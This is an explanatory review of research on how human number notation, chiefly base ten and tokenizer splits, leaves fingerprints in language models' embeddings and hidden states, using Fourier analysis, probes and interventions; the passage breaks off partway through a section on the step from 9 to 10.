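# How human notation shapes the internal representations of language models

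## What a notational fingerprint is and how one is detected

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of the text it learns from follows conventions that people settled on long before computers: numerals in base ten, a week of seven days, a year of twelve months, a particular script, lines of a certain width. Some of these conventions affect how the model represents things internally, most plainly for numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that in many openly available models trained only on text, numbers ending in 7, such as 7, 17, 27 and 937, lie together along certain directions of the model's internal space, apart from numbers ending in 8.

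A notational fingerprint is a feature of a model's internal representation that would be different if people wrote the same content under another convention. One example is a representation that groups seventeen with eighty-seven, which is seventy away, instead of with eighteen, which is next to it. This grouping follows the last digit of the written number rather than the quantity. If people counted in base eight, they would write seventeen as 21 and eighty-seven as 127, which end in different digits. Seventeen would instead share its last digit with twenty-five, which they would write as 31.

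Such fingerprints bear on the larger claim that language models adopt human ways of dividing up the world, including social and moral ones. This claim is easier to test in notation because alternative notations are precisely defined. Anyone can write a number in base eight, but it is much harder to say what English would look like with different moral categories.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

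A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into chunks of up to three digits, so the model receives 482915 as 482 followed by 915.

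For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding, which is the same in every context. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this as a look-up table whose entries are adjusted during training. In the Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) that Fu and colleagues trained for their experiments, each embedding has 1,024 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, which lets us describe embeddings geometrically, in terms of distances, directions and shapes.

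In a Llama 3 model, the "17" and "27" of the opening example are two separate rows of the table, with no 7 in common. Anything the rows share after training comes from how people use the two numbers in text, including how often they use them. People favour round numbers, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites older work in psychology for the claim that the base of the number system determines which numbers serve as landmarks. A model can therefore pick up traces of base ten from number frequencies, even when its tokens don't separate the digits.

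Context enters after the embedding, as the vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the Transformers just mentioned). In each layer a step called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network, the MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the process as repeated addition. With a rescaling step left out, it is

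$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell ,$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$: the vector the model holds for that token position once context has been mixed in. The difference matters for notation. The embedding of 915 is the same in every number that contains it. The hidden state at 915 can carry information about the whole of 482915.

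### Visible, readable, used

Claims about structure in these vectors come in three strengths, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The weakest claim is that the structure is visible, a stronger one is that a probe can decode it, and the strongest is that the model uses it.

Plotting points from a 1,024-dimensional space requires reducing them to a few dimensions. Principal component analysis does this by finding the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a flat picture, such as the well-known circle of months. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn against trusting such pictures too readily, because the method maximises variance and the tidy pattern that results need not match the explanation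 that comes to mind first.

Numbers have an order, which allows a sharper tool. The discrete Fourier transform picks out regular repetition along a sequence. For the embeddings of the integers from 0 to $N-1$, Fu and colleagues compute

$$F_\nu = \frac{e(0) + e(1)\,z + e(2)\,z^2 + \dots + e(N-1)\,z^{N-1}}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad z = e^{-2\pi i \nu}, \quad \nu = k/N.$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, and $N$ is how many numbers there are (1,000 for Llama 3). The frequency $\nu$ counts cycles per step along the number line, so a pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers has frequency $1/T$. The whole number $k$ runs from 0 to $N-1$ and indexes the frequencies. In the definition of $z$, $e$ alone is the base of natural logarithms and $i$ is the square root of −1. The successive powers of $z$ rotate like a clock hand, moving one step with each number and completing a turn every $1/\nu$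 numbers. Where the embeddings vary in step with this rotation, the terms of the sum add up, and elsewhere they cancel. $F_\nu$ has one entry per coordinate of the embedding, and its squared length $\|F_\nu\|^2$ is the power at that frequency. A Fourier spike at period $T$ is a peak in the power at $\nu = 1/T$ relative to nearby frequencies.

Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for every number that ends in 7 and 0 otherwise. With $N = 1{,}000$, the sum is zero except at the frequencies 0, 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10, where the power is 10. Frequencies of 1/10, 2/10 and 5/10 correspond to periods of 10, 5 and 2, so a single decimal feature produces spikes at all three of the periods that turn up in real models.

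Whether the digit is readable is another matter. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property off embeddings or hidden states. The property here is the remainder class, the set of numbers that leave the same remainder on division by a given number; for division by 10 the remainder is simply the final digit. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the largest sum. Blind guessing would get 10% right, so Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which for $T$ equally large classes is

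$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. An accuracy of 55% on final digits gives 0.5.

A probe can score well even when the model doesn't represent the property being tested. With 1,000 numbers and 1,024 coordinates, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the numbers it was trained on is meaningless. Fu and colleagues test on numbers held out from training. Words raise the same problem, since a probe may memorise each word's label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is a control task, in which each word gets a random label. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

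Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics (the frequencies $2/T$, $3/T$ and so on) equals $N$ times the variance of the remainder classes' averages. Each average for a final digit pools a hundred embeddings, so a small difference between averages can produce a clear spike in the spectrum even when the individual numbers overlap too much for any linear probe to read the digit.

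A larger problem is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. The probe is not part of the model, and the information it finds may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer. Even when the model computes a remainder for a purpose, it may not have learned addition in general. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues that a readable final digit does not amount to a rule for adding numbers of any length.

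Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, in which researchers change a hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, a competent model answers the prompt "17 + 5 =" with 22. Researchers can run the model separately on "48 + 5 =" and record the hidden state at 48. They then repeat the original run, but patch in the part of the recorded state that a probe associates with the final digit. If the model adds with that digit, it should now behave as though the first number were 18 and answer 23. An answer of 53 would mean that the patch had carried over the whole number. Researchers can also add a chosen direction to the hidden state, which is called steering, or delete the direction that a probe has found.

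Interventions are better evidence than probes, but they also have weaknesses. Deleting information may leave some of it behind or damage other properties correlated with it, according to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). A null result is also weak evidence, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes counts that a probe reads easily but that no longer affect the answer, and hidden states that flip the answer although a probe gets little out of them. Each of the three claims therefore needs a direct check and can't safely be inferred from another.

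### World, convention and input format

None of these tools shows where a structure came from. It can come from the world, from convention, or from the input format, especially the way the tokenizer splits text. The seasons are part of the world, and writing about the year carries traces of them. The seven-day week and base ten are conventions, since astronomy doesn't fix the length of the week and quantities can also be written in base eight or twelve. These sources can coincide. Between 999 and 1000, a numeral gains a digit by convention, and it also goes from one token to two in Llama 3 because of how engineers designed the tokenizer. A jump in the geometry there could be due to either.

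The representation of the months reflects the world, convention and notation together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) treats the time of year as a hidden variable that influences the use of a large part of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. These patterns reflect the seasons of the northern hemisphere. The division of the year into twelve nearly equal months is a convention, since thirteen months of 28 days would track the sun almost as well. Notation matters for "May", because a word embedding has a single vector for each word form. In lower-case text, the month therefore shares its vector with the verb, and Karkada and colleagues left May out of one of their principal component analyses. A hidden state can separate the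 two meanings when the context makes clear which one applies.

The fingerprint is therefore the number of points on the circle of months and the gaps between them, not the circle itself. Under a thirteen-month calendar, the number and gaps would change, but the names would probably still form a loop because the seasons would still recur. The Islamic calendar is a stricter comparison. Its year is about eleven days shorter than the solar year, so its months drift through the seasons and "ski" is not tied to any particular month. Any loop in those names would have to come from something other than the seasons.

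### Changing the convention

The decisive test is to change the convention, hold the content fixed, and see whether the geometry changes. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) calls the general method, manipulating the data while holding the model constant, controlled rearing. For numbers, one would train two models of the same design from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text as it would be written if people counted in base eight. If the spikes come from the base, the spikes at periods 10 and 5 should disappear from the second model and new ones should appear at 8 and 4. The spike at period 2 should stay, because even numbers end in an even digit in both bases, so it is poor evidence for base ten in particular.

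No text exists from a world that counts in eights, and converting the numerals in ordinary text to base eight is a poor substitute. The conversion turns 100 into 144, but people who think in base ten chose to write about a hundred of something, and the converted text still reflects that choice. If a number is a single token both before and after the conversion, only the token's name has changed, and the patterns in the text are the same as before. The conversion can make a difference only for longer numbers, which the tokenizer splits into pieces, or in text where someone has also changed which numbers are common.

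The tokenizer is a further complication. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), which applies controlled rearing to grammar, trains a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each altered corpus, with three random seeds per corpus. It also builds a new tokenizer for each corpus so that no version of the language is at a disadvantage. With numerals, however, a new tokenizer would change both the base and where numbers are split, because three digits reach 999 in base ten but only 511 in base eight. Separating the effect of the convention from that of the input format also requires a run that changes where the tokenizer splits numerals but leaves the numerals themselves unchanged.

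One easier substitute is to compare models of languages whose speakers already follow different conventions, but *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) explains that such comparisons are hard to interpret because the corpora also differ in source, size and vocabulary. Another is to vary the notation only in the prompt. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives trained models numbers in both ordinary decimal and scientific notation, such as 570 and 5.7 × 10². This tests whether a model represents two spellings of the same quantity similarly. It cannot show how the model would have developed if it had been trained on another convention, and both spellings use base ten.

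The full test is expensive. Barez and colleagues regard controlled changes to the training data as potentially the strongest evidence about where a capability comes from, but note that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale. The main exception they cite is a set of three models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, and that work did not concern notation. Fu and colleagues did change the number base, but in small models that saw only addition problems. Those problems lack people's preference for round numbers, along with everything else that people put into text.

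## Base ten in the number embeddings of many models

OpenAI's GPT-2-XL has a separate token for each number from 0 to 520. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of these 521 tokens and found clear peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Embeddings from other models trained on general text had similar peaks. Each of these periods is 10 divided by a whole number, as one would expect from a feature that tracks the final digit.

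The peaks were absent when Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on only addition problems, with numbers up to 260, so practice at arithmetic did not create the pattern. That network got 94.4% of the test sums right, against 99.7% for the version that had first learned from text. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, got 54% from scratch, but 100% in each of five runs when it started with fixed embeddings from a text-trained model. Those embeddings also record how large each number is, so the improvement can't be attributed to their decimal part alone. More direct evidence comes from filtering the outputs of GPT-2-XL's layers. Removing the components with periods of about 10 or less cut the model's accuracy from 99.7% to 27.1%.

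Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied hidden states in two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They started from the models' mistakes. When the models get 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, they are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In Llama's sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. A model that added quantities with a little noise would, by contrast, mostly miss by one or two.

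They then trained a separate probe for each digit place. Each probe maps a hidden state to two coordinates and is trained to place them near the digit's point on a circle, where the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced in order. The angle gives the digit, and the digits together give the number. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for digits in other bases typically scored below 20%, although base 5 did better. Treating the whole number as a single angle worked less than 1% of the time.

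Mistral's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so it is unsurprising that the model represents numbers digit by digit. Llama's tokenizer has one token for each number up to 999, but the result was nearly the same. The probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, though Levy and Geva had trained them only on numerals.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which for the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Intervening on a straight-line representation of size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in some other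 form. Levy and Geva presume that the base is ten because of the training data, but they did not test this.

### Spikes from counting alone

Fu and colleagues tested this, first by looking for the spikes in a much wider range of systems. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in nine language models, including recent Transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 and models with other designs, such as Mamba and Kimi-Linear. They also appeared in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a vector based on the words around it. The same spikes then appeared without a model, when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a single value, its frequency in the training text.

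A small example shows how counting alone can do this. Take the numbers 0 to 99, and suppose that people write them all equally often, except that each multiple of 10 has an extra frequency $a$. The equal part adds nothing at any frequency except zero, because the clock hand of the Fourier transform makes whole turns and the contributions cancel. The extra part has only ten terms, one for each multiple of 10. At frequency $\nu = k/100$ it gives

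$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}}\sum_{m=0}^{9} a\,e^{-2\pi i\,(k/100)\,10m} = \frac{a}{10}\sum_{m=0}^{9} e^{-2\pi i\,km/10}.$$

If $k$ is a multiple of 10, every term in the last sum is 1, so the sum is 10 and $F_\nu = a$. For any other $k$, the terms are evenly spaced around a circle and sum to zero. The power is therefore $a^2$ at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10 and zero at all other frequencies except frequency zero, where it only reflects the overall average. Frequencies above 1/2 mirror those below it, which leaves the periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2.

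If people also favour multiples of 5, with an extra frequency $b$ on top, the same calculation adds $2b$ to $F_\nu$ at 2/10, 4/10, 6/10 and 8/10, because there are twenty such multiples. The power at periods 5 and 2.5 rises to $(a+2b)^2$, while periods 10 and 3⅓ stay at $a^2$. This accounts for the period of 2.5 in GPT-2-XL. But it also predicts a peak at 3⅓ as high as the one at 10, and Zhou and colleagues do not list 3⅓ among the peaks that stood out, so a preference for multiples of 5 and 10 can't be all that shapes those embeddings.

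Real text favours round numbers, partly because people often need only an approximate figure. *Rounding and magnitude* gives the example of "200 people at the meeting", which is acceptable even if the count was 197 or 204. Its analysis of every number in two large English corpora found that roundness predicts how often a number occurs, especially among larger numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) studied more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that size and roundness affect frequency (*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*). In Dutch, English, German and French, the favoured numbers include those produced from ten and its powers by doubling and halving, such as 20, 50 and 25.

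People would approximate in any base, but those who counted in eights would presumably say "about sixty-four", which they would write as 100. The spikes therefore reflect base-ten notation, but only superficially, since a model can acquire them just by learning how common each number is.

### A spike without a readable digit

Fu and colleagues prove that power at the harmonics of period 10 is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the final digit.

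The first half of the theorem holds because, if the power at all the harmonics is zero, the ten remainder classes have the same average embedding. Logistic regression, the method behind the paper's linear probes, then does best on those numbers by giving every digit equal probability. The theorem's wording is slightly too strong, because it rules out every linear probe. For example, if three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three odd numbers sit at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but the rule "negative means even" classifies four of the six correctly.

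The second half needs an example in which the power is high and the digit is unreadable. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder on division by $T$. For $T = 10$, $r$ is the final digit and $m$ is whatever stands before it, so 937 has $r = 7$ and $m = 93$. Now give each number an embedding with a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm .$$

The constant $A$ sets how far apart the final digits lie, and $B$ sets how far numbers with the same final digit spread out. When we average over all the numbers with a given final digit, the $Bm$ part comes to the same value for every digit. Only $A$ separates the averages, and the total power at the harmonics is

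$$\Phi_T = \frac{N A^2 (T^2-1)}{12},$$

in which $B$ does not appear.

With 1,000 numbers, $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can read the final digit perfectly. Raising $B$ to 5 leaves the total power at the harmonics unchanged, but 8, 17, 26 and 35 now all map to 40. The thousand numbers share just 109 points, and no point holds two numbers with the same final digit. Since a classifier gives one answer per point, it can classify at most 109 numbers correctly, or 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. The power at frequency 1/10 is still about a hundred times that of its neighbours, so a plot of the spectrum would show a sharp spike.

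The published proof uses a still larger $B$, above $9A$, and reaches the same 10.9% ceiling for linear probes, but at that setting the spike has almost disappeared. When $B = 10A$, the embedding is $A$ times $n$, an ordinary number line, and its spectrum falls smoothly with no peak at 1/10. The theorem is about total power, which can be large without a visible peak. The case $A = B$ is closer to what happens in real models.

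### Which models and which texts make the digit readable

To see when models go beyond the spike, Fu and colleagues trained four networks of roughly 300 million parameters (232 million for the smallest) on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text, all with Llama 3's tokenizer. One was a Transformer. The other three were recurrent networks, which process a text in order and carry a running summary forward. They were an LSTM, which is an older design, and the newer Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

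All four models developed the spikes. The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's, but the Transformer scored much higher on the probes. Its kappa for the final digit (here out of 100) was 85.4, compared with 77.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 76.7 for Mamba-2, while the LSTM stayed at chance. Part of this gap comes from the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. The LSTM used AdamW, while the other three scores come from models trained with Muon. With AdamW the Transformer scored 72.1, still far above the LSTM.

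The LSTM's embeddings resemble the constructed example with a large $B$. The averages for the ten final digits are far apart, but the numbers within each class vary so much in the same directions that the classes overlap. The embeddings' spectrum closely matches that of the raw number frequencies, so the LSTM seems to have learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. Cutting the model from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, the repeated addition that Transformers use, raised kappa to 39.

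The researchers then kept the Transformer and Muon fixed and changed the training. Some changes left the text alone but limited how much of it the network could combine, either by cutting it into short windows or by blocking attention between numbers. Two others kept the words in place but changed the numbers. The swapped version replaced them, in order, with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus. The resampled version replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs overall.

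| Change | Kappa for the final digit |
|---|---|
| None (windows of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled | chance |

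The probe predicts the final digit correctly about 87% of the time for the original text and 36% after swapping. The spikes barely changed in any of these runs, even when resampling preserved only the numbers' frequencies.

How well the digit can be read therefore depends on both the words and the numbers that appear nearby. Kappa is 45.0 when numbers can't interact and only the words contribute, and 28.8 when numbers are swapped so that only their order is realistic. The Transformer also learns more from these patterns than two simpler ways of building word vectors from the same text, word2vec and a table of co-occurrence scores called PPMI, which reached 29.3 and 27.1. The experiments don't show which phrases are responsible, but prices that end in 9 are a plausible example.

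Other remainders test whether the structure is decimal. Whether a number is odd or even was the easiest to read, at 96.1, but the remainder on division by 5, which scored 63.5, is better evidence for base ten. Remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, scored near chance.

This contrast fades in some larger models. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight existing models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The probes read remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in all of them. But they also scored 99.8 for division by 3 in Llama 3 8B, and 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9 in DeepSeek-V3. A large model's embeddings can therefore hold a lot of number structure that has no special connection with base ten. Some of it may reflect other conventions, such as dozens and hours, or may come from the model having learned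 more arithmetic.

There is also some evidence that the richer structure is useful. When both Transformers were trained further on addition, the one first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on text with resampled numbers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the final digit, though, because resampling also destroyed every other meaningful use of numbers.

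### How similar the representations are across models

Models with spikes at the same periods could still arrange the numbers quite differently. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, argue that the arrangement is also nearly universal. They compared eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they measured how similar each number's embedding is to every other's, then checked whether these similarities agreed between models. For every pair of models, the similarities agreed more closely for numbers than for a random sample of word pieces, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

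All eight models also had the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but random word pieces showed no comparable agreement.

They also call the representations interchangeable, and the most direct support comes from tests within individual models. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, a probe trained to read numbers from one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. In six models, a probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the missing layer, though again less reliable when that layer was the first or last. A model therefore keeps numbers in much the same form as it processes them. Moving one model's number embeddings into another would be a stronger test of interchangeability between models.

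Their probes look for sine waves, but it is the particular periods of the waves that make these representations decimal. A pattern that repeated every seven numbers would also be a wave. Accurate arithmetic does not require such waves in the embeddings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found little of the pattern in OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. The later comparison left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so its near-universal agreement does not cover this exception.

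All of its models were also centred on English. Štefánik and colleagues note that Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands and use two sets of numerals. A model trained mainly on Chinese would be a good test of whether grouping affects number embeddings. It would be a weaker test of the effect of the base, since Chinese numerals are also decimal.

### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

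Changing the base itself is the more direct test. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on addition problems with numbers of up to six digits, written in base 10, 15 or 16. With base 10, probes read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. With base 15, they did the same for 3, 5 and 15. The periods had followed the notation. (Zhou and colleagues found no such structure after training on addition alone, but their numbers were single tokens, and the way a tokenizer splits numbers matters a great deal here.)

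In base 16, however, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies, and the probes did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues believe this is because of how each base factorises. In base ten, finding the last digit of a sum splits into two smaller problems: whether the sum is odd or even, and what remainder it leaves on division by 5. For example, 7 + 8 is odd because one number is odd and the other is even. Their remainders on division by 5 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and so leave 0. The only odd digit divisible by 5 is 5, which is the last digit of 15. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that two such answers identify exactly one digit, provided the two divisors share no common factor.

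Base 15 splits in the same way into 3 and 5. Base 16 does not, because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, and the remainder on division by 8 already determines the remainders for 4 and 2. Combining these smaller remainders therefore can't give the final digit, so a network has less to gain from learning them.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Other researchers have trained small Transformers on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, and those networks place the numbers on circles. Because 113 is prime, this task can't be split into smaller problems either. But it builds the wrap-around into every answer, which may be why it succeeds where base 16 failed. Testing more bases would help settle the matter. If factorisation is what counts, base 12 should produce readable remainders for 3 and 4, while bases 8 and 9 should fail as 16 did.

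The failure of base 16 also applies only to networks that learn from sums. Networks that learn from text can pick up the base from people's preference for round numbers. In a society that wrote in base 16, the round numbers would be multiples of sixteen, and the calculation with extra frequency $a$ would work for them as it does for multiples of ten, because it doesn't use the factors of the base. A model trained on that society's text should therefore show spikes at multiples of 1/16, whether or not its final digits were readable.

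### Puzzles in other bases

A decimal layout inside a model does not necessarily prevent it from working in another base. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined this using only the models' answers. It used ten puzzles from linguistics competitions, each about the number words of a different language, including Gumatj (base 5), Ndom (base 6), Northern Pame (base 8), Yoruba (base 20) and Umbu-Ungu (base 24).

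OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, often failed these puzzles in their usual form, which leaves the arithmetic unstated, as "twenty-three" does for 20 + 3. When the researchers wrote out the operations with + and ×, it solved nearly all of the puzzles in the same unfamiliar bases. A much smaller open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also improved with the familiar symbols. The main obstacle was working out that the words implied sums and products.

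In a second experiment, which varied only the base, Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote simple puzzles for every base from 4 to 19 except 10, each in two versions with different symbols. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them. The older GPT-4 failed the puzzles in bases 12 and 16 in one version, and GPT-3.5 failed many.

These puzzles may be easier than they look. In a sample from the same set of experiments, AB is 51, AC is 57 and DB is 41, and the task is to find DC. The answer is 57 + 41 − 51 = 47, because swapping B for C adds 6 whatever the first symbol is. This shortcut works in any base, so a model could solve puzzles like this without working out which base they use. The competition puzzles with written-out operations are better evidence that an unfamiliar base is not a major obstacle, although their plus and times signs provide much of the structure that a solver would otherwise have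 to infer.

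## Written digits and token boundaries in number representations

In base ten, 299 and 300 have no digits in common. In base eight, they are 453 and 454, which differ only in the last digit. How alike the two numbers look depends on the notation, although they differ by one in any base. A model that treats 299 and 300 as less alike because of their digits shows an effect of notation separate from the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

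Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, measures how alike two strings look. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Going from 100 to 200 takes one substitution, while going from 299 to 300 takes three.

### Ratings of similarity

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1, for every pair from 0 to 999. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from edit distance and from a distance in size,

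$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|},$$

which is simply 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (A tiny constant added to both numbers takes care of zero.) The distance between 100 and 200 is 0.5, and so is the distance between 400 and 800. This reflects a finding from psychology that people perceive numbers roughly by their ratios.

Together, the two distances explained an average of 72.6% of the variance in the ratings across the six models. Marjieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with each number wrapped in int() or str(), which in programming mark a value as a whole number or as a string of characters.

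| Prompt | Both distances | Size alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The last two columns add up to more than the first because numbers of similar size often share digits. Once size is in the model, edit distance adds about 12 percentage points for plain numbers, 21 with str() and less than 8 with int(), which is a better measure of the effect of appearance. The plain question is ambiguous, since a person might also call 331 and 231 similar because of their digits. But appearance still had some influence when the prompt marked the numbers as integers.

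Llama 3.1 encodes 331 and 231 each as a single token, so it must have learned from text which numbers share digits. Mixtral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the shared digits are already in the input.

Marjieh and colleagues also gave three of the models the same numbers in base 4 and base 8, with a label that stated the base. In base 4, edit distance alone explained 37% of the variance in the ratings from Llama 3.1 70B, up from 11% in base ten, while the share explained by size alone fell from 78% to 34%. GPT-4o's ratings changed in the same direction, but less. Tokenization may account for some of this shift, because 999 becomes 33213 in base 4, which Llama's tokenizer has to split. Some of the shift may also come from models processing the numbers as base ten despite the label, which would make their ratings fit the true sizes less well.

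The researchers trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for size and one for edit distance, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. On about 250,000 pairs, the predictions of the size probe had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances, compared with 0.65 for the edit-distance probe. Both kinds of information can therefore be read from that hidden state, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether the rating depends on them.

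In a more practical task, the models had to choose between test tubes. For example, someone needs a compound at a concentration of 331 parts per million, and the available tubes contain 231 and 357. The closer value is 357, but 231 looks more like 331. On 6,474 such problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose the similar-looking number 37% of the time, the 70B version 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.41%.

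Guessing would produce 50% errors, so the smallest model may have just been bad at comparing long numbers. Showing that similar digits caused its errors would also require problems in which the wrong answer is just as far from the target but looks nothing like it. GPT-4o's low error rates also show that a model can rate numbers partly by appearance and still choose by size when the task requires it.

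### Vectors for whole phrases

More recent evidence comes from text-embedding models, which turn a phrase into a single vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of these models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. In two of the most widely downloaded, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

To find out why, they took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared each model's similarities with the numerical differences and with two versions of edit distance, one counted in characters and the other in tokens. In 19 of the 24 models, at least one version of edit distance fitted better than numerical difference. For pairs of whole numbers, the character version was ahead in all 24.

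This comparison somewhat disadvantages numerical size as a predictor, because it uses plain differences instead of ratios. When Marjieh and colleagues switched from ratios to plain differences, their combined fit fell from 72.6% to 56.7%. Still, the gap is large in some models, such as Google's EmbeddingGemma, where the rank correlation was 0.52 with edit distance and 0.03 with numerical difference.

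Opitz and Michail also tested whether the vectors encode quantities more accurately than the usual similarity score shows. They trained a linear probe to reweight the coordinates, but the average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Larger models were not consistently better. Text-embedding models learn mainly from examples of texts that belong together or apart. This training may do little to make them represent quantities accurately, so these results don't carry over directly to models that generate text.

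The relations between numbers can also stay the same when their written form changes. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the numerals 1 to 9 with the words "one" to "nine". In a two-dimensional plot of representations from BERT, an older language model, numerals and words occupied separate regions but were arranged similarly within each. In Qwen2.5-Math, the same direction separated odd from even numbers in both forms.

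### The step from 9 to 10

Numerals also differ in length, and the base determines where the length changes. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested whether there is extra distance between models' representations of numbers on either side of such a boundary. It covered six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3 8B and one model each from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families.

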